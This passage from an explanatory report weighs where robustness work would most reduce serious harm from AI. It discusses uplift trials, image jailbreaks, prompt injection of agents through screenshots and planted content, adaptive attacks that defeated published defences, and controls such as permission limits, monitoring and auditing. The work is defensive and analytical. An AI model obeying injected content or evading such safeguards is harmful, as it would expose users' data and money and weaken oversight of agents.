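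Ratios also make the contrast look larger than it is. Zhang's participants gained about 12 percentage points from a very low starting level and Active Site's gained 13.5 points in cell culture from a high one, but the odds ratios are about 4.2 and 1.8. The contrast is larger for cloning, where the group with models did slightly worse than the group without.

In one of Zhang's task sets, the models didn't help. Participants scored 58% without models and 53% with them. They had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues think this saved them most of the searching that a model would otherwise have saved. If their explanation is right, a model helps less with planning when someone already has the right documents. This result is less reliable than the others, though, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

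Zhang and colleagues say it is an urgent open question how their results carry over to a physical laboratory. AISI offers a little evidence that they do. In its internal studies, beginners who had a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI doesn't give success rates or say how many would have succeeded without a model. Heavy users may also have been more determined, the same problem as with the photographs. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of models was not clearly related to success at cell culture, but the results were uncertain enough that a useful effect is still possible.

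The results may be mixed partly because of who took part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with beginners could underestimate the risk from someone with a biology degree. Neither bench trial tested people with substantial laboratory experience.

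### What a trial of pictures would need

As of early November 2026, there appears to be no published randomised trial in which beginners worked at a bench with 2026 models, or with live video from any model. Newer tests mostly have no human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, for example, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data.

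To measure the uplift from photographs, researchers would need at least three groups: one with the internet only, one that can type to a model, and one that can also send it photographs. A fourth group could use live video. The second and third groups should use the same model, so that only the photographs differ. The Los Alamos team changed the model and the interface together, and Active Site let everyone with a model send images, so neither study can isolate the uplift from photographs.

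Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 55% of people succeed at a task when they can only type, and that photographs raise this to 69%, the same improvement Active Site found between its two groups in cell culture. Researchers would need about 185 people per group, or about 555 for three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If photographs added only half as much, researchers would need roughly four times as many people. Active Site's trial had 153 people in all, and each could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

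Trials on this scale can't keep up with new models. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were already out of date. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps people, then recreating those moments with video, audio and text. Researchers could then test each new model on the same recorded situations at little cost. A recording can't respond to advice, though, so they would still have to check occasionally that models with better scores also help real beginners more.

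## Where robustness work would reduce serious harm most

Developers and funders have to decide which attacks to work on first, although nobody has measured how much harm most of them would cause. Four criteria can help:

1. Severity: how bad is the worst realistic outcome?
2. Marginal risk: how much harm does the attack add beyond what attackers could do by other routes?
3. Feasibility: do the people likely to try it have the access, skill and patience it takes?
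4. Remedy: is there a defence that works at an acceptable cost?

The first three determine the expected harm $H$ that an attack adds. If a remedy removes a share $r$ of that harm and costs $k$, then the value of working on it is

$$V = \frac{H \times r}{k}$$

Suppose one threat adds 100 expected deaths a year, and a $10 million programme would prevent 1% of them, saving one life a year. Another threat adds only 5 expected deaths a year, but the same money would prevent 60% of them, saving three lives. The money is then better spent on the smaller threat. If researchers found a way to prevent 10% of the deaths from the larger threat for the same money, the larger threat would become the better choice, so a severe threat with no good remedy is a reason to fund research into finding one.

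Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarises an agenda that the security company wrote with RAND and others. Many of the agenda's most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out, while the most cost-effective are basic measures such as shared resources and ways of responding to incidents.

In a study that collected expert judgements over several rounds, experts named weapons and cyberattacks among the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm within five years, according to MIT Sloan. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, even if organisations made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks (MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). But they gave all 24 risks in the study more than 5%. If the risks were independent, that would imply at least a 71% chance of some catastrophe, so the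 numbers are probably more useful for ranking the risks than as probabilities.

### How four threats score

The ratings in this table are judgements that draw on published experiments, which used different models and standards of success. An informed reader could reasonably move many of the ratings up or down a step.

| Threat | Severity | Marginal risk | Feasibility for the likely attacker | Remedy |
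|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who jailbreak a model with images | Very high: a weapon or a major cyberattack | Low on most models, unknown on the best-defended | Medium: readable pictures are cheap, but developers can ban accounts | Fairly good: output classifiers and bans |
| Third-party content aimed at agents | Usually medium, high if the agent can publish software or control infrastructure | High for planted content, low for optimised pixels where plain words would work | High against small open-weight models, low against the newest commercial ones | Good: limits on what the agent may do |
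| Attacks on robots and vehicles | Usually medium: a few people near the machine | Low to medium, because cruder methods exist | Medium: someone usually has to go to the scene | Good: a separate safety controller |
| Photographs or video of weapons work | Very high | Unknown, possibly high where typing is a poor substitute | Easy to ask, hard to carry out | Poor: honest work can look the same |

The marginal risk ratings are the least certain. A trial in which beginners did much better with photographs than with typing alone would raise the last rating, and a test showing no gap between image and text safeguards on the best models would lower the first.

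### Guarding catastrophic requests first

One position is that developers should concentrate on the few requests that could lead to mass deaths. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* proposes judging a jailbreak by whether it produces useful answers that enable dangerous misuse, not by whether the model answers everything it would normally refuse. It calls for benchmarks that measure how much harm a jailbreak adds and estimate which jailbreaks real people would find with different amounts of resources. It doesn't say that other attacks should wait, but many published image jailbreaks would matter little by this standard.

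The company's own safeguards follow similar priorities. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025) lists retraining, filters on questions and answers, and restricted access among such measures. *Expert Survey*, in which 53 experts rated 105 research areas, also found strong support for testing whether models have dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattacks. Developers can use such tests to see where safeguards are needed, but the tests don't provide those safeguards.

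A short list of forbidden outputs may also be easier to guard, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context, whereas an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that a model can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways. A user can also split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

That reply is the best objection to this position. A safeguard against catastrophic requests has to recognise them, and a plain photograph of a failed culture may contain nothing that marks the request as dangerous. The safeguard also would not stop a hijacked coding agent from publishing a stolen key, since publishing code is part of the agent's job.

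### Securing agents first

Others would start with agents. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), which the funder Schmidt Sciences produced with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls agent security essential and argues that existing methods, such as looking for the signatures of known attacks, can't handle systems that behave unpredictably and connect to new tools. The American think tank CNAS (2026) adds that ordinary software follows instructions written in advance, while an agent interprets what it reads and chooses its own actions. Organisations therefore have to trust the agent's judgement as well as its execution. CNAS warns that without good security frameworks, companies will either adopt agents too cautiously or carry on until a serious breach forces them to stop.

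Sun and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for limiting the whole system instead of perfecting the model. They adapt a formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the meaningful content that the model extracts, $N$ is noise, including any that an attacker adds, and $B$ is what the system allows an agent to do. Defences inside the model improve $S/N$, but with diminishing returns. Raising the ratio from 15 to 31 increases the logarithm from 4 to 5, and reaching 6 takes a ratio of 63. Changing $B$ has a proportional effect. Sun and colleagues also scored 15 defences on their own index and found that limits on the system protected more consistently across types of attack.

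The formula is an analogy, so it can't prove much about real agents. Sun and colleagues measure $B$ by the variety of actions an agent may take, so cutting 64 equally likely actions to four would lower it from 6 bits to 2. But if one of the remaining four is paying an invoice, that may be all a thief needs. The practical argument doesn't depend on the formula, because an agent that can't send data out can't leak a file, whatever it has read in a picture.

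A sceptic could answer that companies will pay for agent security anyway, because they lose customers when attackers hijack their products. Companies have less commercial reason to stop a user from getting help with a weapon that harms somebody else, so public and charitable money might do more good if spent on preventing that kind of misuse.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* accepts part of this. It expects market forces to solve some of the problems that arise when agents with different owners interact, and offers funding for work on the rest. The market may also do little for volunteers who maintain important software, or for people who run small open-weight agents without a vendor's safeguards.

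Open Philanthropy, another large funder, had different priorities in 2025. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) was part of a call offering roughly $40 million in grants across 21 areas of safety research. In the section on jailbreaks, the funder favored work on rules trained into a model over work on instructions given in a prompt, which are what prompt injection studies usually test. It was also more interested in accidental harm than in deliberate attacks.

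Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) mainly wanted to study models that competently pursue a harmful goal, because it expected simple mistakes to become rarer as models improved. By that standard, an image that makes a model mislabel a cat is a low priority, but one that makes an agent find and send out passwords could qualify. The funder warned that its list of research areas favoured those its staff knew well and wasn't an objective ranking.

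### Closing every input channel

A third position is that attackers will look for whichever input has the weakest protection. If an attacker can use any channel, their chance of success is that of the best one:

$$A = \max(A_{text},\, A_{image},\, A_{audio})$$

Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time through text, 20% through images and 8% through audio. Halving the success rate for text would leave the attacker's best chance at 20%, while stopping the image attacks would lower it to 8%.

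*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to web agents. Most defences against prompt injection expect text such as a page's HTML, so they are little use to an agent that works only from screenshots. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), an American government research agenda, similarly calls for security across the whole system instead of fixed defences around the model. Its five research challenges on adversarial robustness cover poisoned training data, attackers who adapt, groups of agents, systems that keep learning, and better benchmarks, but none is specific to images.

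The objection is that this approach can take a lot of work before it prevents any harm. In the example, work on audio achieves nothing until someone secures the image channel. If a user can get the same help from an open-weight model, closing all three channels may still achieve very little. Each new filter also adds false alarms. Six independent filters that each block 2% of harmless inputs would together block about 11%.

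The case for closing image channels is stronger when the attacker has no other channel, as with a seller who can upload only a product photograph.

### Adversarial images as a test bed

According to *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey, Nicholas Carlini and others argued that adversarial images help measure progress towards human-level ability. A system can outperform people on ordinary images and still do far worse than them on altered ones. Dan Hendrycks and a co-author include adversarial robustness among the research areas relevant to humanity's survival.

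Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, make the most detailed case for studying simple problems like this. They argue that research on attacks has become harder in three ways since it moved from image classifiers to language models:

- Problems are harder to define. An attack on a classifier succeeds if a small change to the picture produces the wrong label. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which is partly subjective, and the attacker can write anything.
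- Problems are harder to solve. A program can follow gradients through pixel values to find an effective attack, but it can't adjust words by tiny amounts. People still find better jailbreaks than programs do.
- Results are harder to evaluate. AI judges make mistakes, and companies update closed models without announcing it, so other teams may be unable to repeat an experiment.

Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for a paper on attacks, exposing a real security problem or advancing scientific understanding, and they want researchers to state which one they are pursuing. To advance understanding, they recommend studying narrow problems with clear rules, such as attacks that may change an image's pixels only slightly. If researchers can't solve those, they argue, there is little hope of solving the messier problems of language models.

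Rando and colleagues also distinguish average protection from protection against the worst case. Cutting the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 50% to 1% is a big improvement on average, but an attacker who keeps trying may still get through. They think the field has made progress on average protection but barely any on the worst case.

Imperfect protection can still reduce harm, though. When a jailbreak takes hours instead of minutes, as AISI found with the later of the two systems it tested, a determined group could still manage it, but many other people couldn't or wouldn't. If the main danger is a well-funded programme, worst-case robustness matters most, but making jailbreaks slower and harder helps against people with little time or skill.

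Images have two drawbacks as the test bed. The small-change problem is still unsolved after more than a decade, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that other researchers quickly found errors or gaps in the testing of most proposed defences. More importantly, programs find the best attacks on image classifiers, whereas skilled people often find the best attacks on language models, so a problem designed for automatic search leaves out much of what makes language models hard to defend. The most useful lesson from the small-change problem so far may be that a defence isn't secure just because it stops the attacks its designers tried.

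### What happens when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested that lesson on 12 published defences for language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored its attacks to each defence and allowed them plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero.

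Two defences tried to make the owner's request stand out from outside text. Attack success rates against them rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95%. Against a model trained to resist known injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks also got past three of four separate detectors over 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

The team also held a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the participants found a successful attack for every test in a selected set, while an automated search found one for 69% of them. Hundreds of people had an advantage over one program, but the result still shows that a defence can withstand an automated search and fail against people.

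These were text attacks, and Nasr and colleagues asked whether each defence could be broken, not what resources a real attacker would need. The automated search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a seller planting a picture on someone else's page wouldn't see. The findings still seem relevant to images, since the AdaptiveVPI benchmark found much the same for pop-ups in screenshots. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having because they stop some unskilled attackers, but combining several didn't solve the problem.

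### Matching remedies to threats

One way to judge a remedy is to ask whether it would still work against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. A filter that recognises suspicious pictures might fail against such an attacker, but a rule that an agent can't make payments would still work if ordinary software enforced it and the model couldn't change it.

This table, also a judgement, shows which threats each remedy can help with:

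| Remedy | Image jailbreaks by users | Planted content | Robots and vehicles | Photographs of weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | Yes | A little | A little | Partly |
| Image-aware input filter | Partly | Partly | Partly | A little |
| Adversarially trained encoder | Optimised pixels only | Optimised pixels only | Optimised patches only | No |
| Limits on permissions | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No |
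| Confirmation by a person | No | Yes, for rare actions | Only for slow decisions | No |
| Separation of trusted and untrusted content | No | Yes | Partly | No |

The last three remedies protect an owner from a stranger. They do little when the owner is trying to cause harm, because the owner would approve the dangerous action. Photographs of weapons work have the fewest remedies, so developers have to rely more on checking who the user is.

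**Output classifiers** check the model's answer, so they can help against image jailbreaks, as Azulay's test of the visual cipher showed. But they need extra computing for every answer and lead to refusals for some honest biologists and security staff. Tests can also overstate how well these classifiers work. Rando and colleagues point out that a classifier that resembles the AI judge scoring the test can get a near-perfect score because both miss the same dangerous answers.

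**Image-aware input filters** check pictures before the model acts on them. SnapGuard, which Du and colleagues built for screenshot agents, checks how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot, because the team found that malicious content tends to make it unusually even. It also looks for phrases that urge the agent to act, after inverting near-white areas to help software read faint text.

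SnapGuard's score in their tests was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for asking GPT-4o to check the page. This score, called F1, combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of attacks caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A filter that caught three quarters of attacks, and whose alarms were right three quarters of the time, would score 0.75. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per check and GPT-4o took 14.50. Over 40 pages, SnapGuard would add a delay of about 72 seconds and GPT-4o nearly 10 minutes.

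Attacks are much rarer in daily use than in tests, so most of the alarms a filter raises in daily use would probably be false. Suppose one page in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter catches 75% of those but also flags 2% of harmless pages. In a million pages, it would catch 75 attacks and raise about 20,000 false alarms. Attackers can also learn to avoid the filter, as they did with SnapGuard in the AdaptiveVPI tests.

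**Adversarially trained encoders** learn from pictures that a program has altered to fool them. During training, the program keeps searching for the worst small change $\delta$ to each picture, and the encoder's weights $\theta$ adjust to cope with it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner search finds the change that makes the encoder's output $f_\theta$ furthest from the correct answer $y$. Nasr and colleagues say that only training that includes this kind of search has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the search covers. Such training doesn't help against a readable instruction, because even a perfect encoder would read it correctly and pass it on.

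If the search takes ten steps per picture, training also needs roughly 11 times as much computing. Gilmer and colleagues found that many older defences of this general kind also made models worse on ordinary pictures. Open Philanthropy says that adversarial training of language models works poorly on new attacks and weakens general abilities.

Open Philanthropy therefore wants alternatives, including methods that search for dangerous patterns in a model's internal activity rather than for inputs that cause them. Such a method might cover both pictures and text, because the model converts both into vectors, but that would need testing.

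**Limits on permissions** give an agent only the access its task requires. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes this the first principle in its companion report on managing the risks of agents. An assistant that can spend at most $50 a day can't lose more than that to a thief, however often attacks succeed. This holds whether the attacks come through a picture, an email or a sound.

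DARPA recommends designing these limits on the assumption that the agent itself may be untrustworthy. Limits designed this way could also contain an agent that causes harm without any attacker, which makes them more worthwhile than a defence against pictures alone. Their main drawback is that they make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can't send email can't answer the owner's messages. Owners may grant broad access to avoid this problem and never revoke it.

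Sun and colleagues would add an automatic shutdown for when other defences fail. That could limit the damage, but an attacker who couldn't steal anything might trigger the shutdown to stop the owner's work.

**Confirmation by a person** means that the agent stops before an important action and asks its owner to approve it. DARPA suggests doing this only for high-stakes actions, because checking every action would be too slow. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each check takes 10 seconds, the owner would spend over five and a half hours a day on checks. Checking only the riskiest 1% would take just over three minutes.

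DARPA also suggests monitoring other actions without making the agent wait, and auditing a sample. If auditors check a random 2% of actions, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 50 malicious actions, but only a 2% chance of seeing a theft carried out in a single action. Confirmation also depends on the person recognising the danger, and the Ghostcommit attack made that difficult by disguising the passwords.

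**Separation of trusted and untrusted content** keeps a stranger's words or pictures from controlling what the agent does. The weak version marks outside content and asks the model not to obey it. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked this way. In a stronger version, one model plans the task using only the owner's request. A second model reads the outside content but can't use any tools, and ordinary software passes back only the kind of information the plan called for.

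For a shopper looking for a cheap rug, the second model might return only a product number and a price. A doctored photograph could still make it report the wrong price or choose the wrong rug, but it couldn't make the agent send out the shopper's address. However, this design works badly for requests such as "follow the instructions in my manager's email", where the outside content is supposed to determine the action.

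Separation is also easier in a document pipeline, which can track which files came from a stranger and keep them apart, than in an agent that works from screenshots. The agent has to decide where to click using a single picture that combines the shop's buttons, the seller's photographs and perhaps its owner's messages. Permission limits are easier to apply to such an agent because they don't require anyone to sort these parts.
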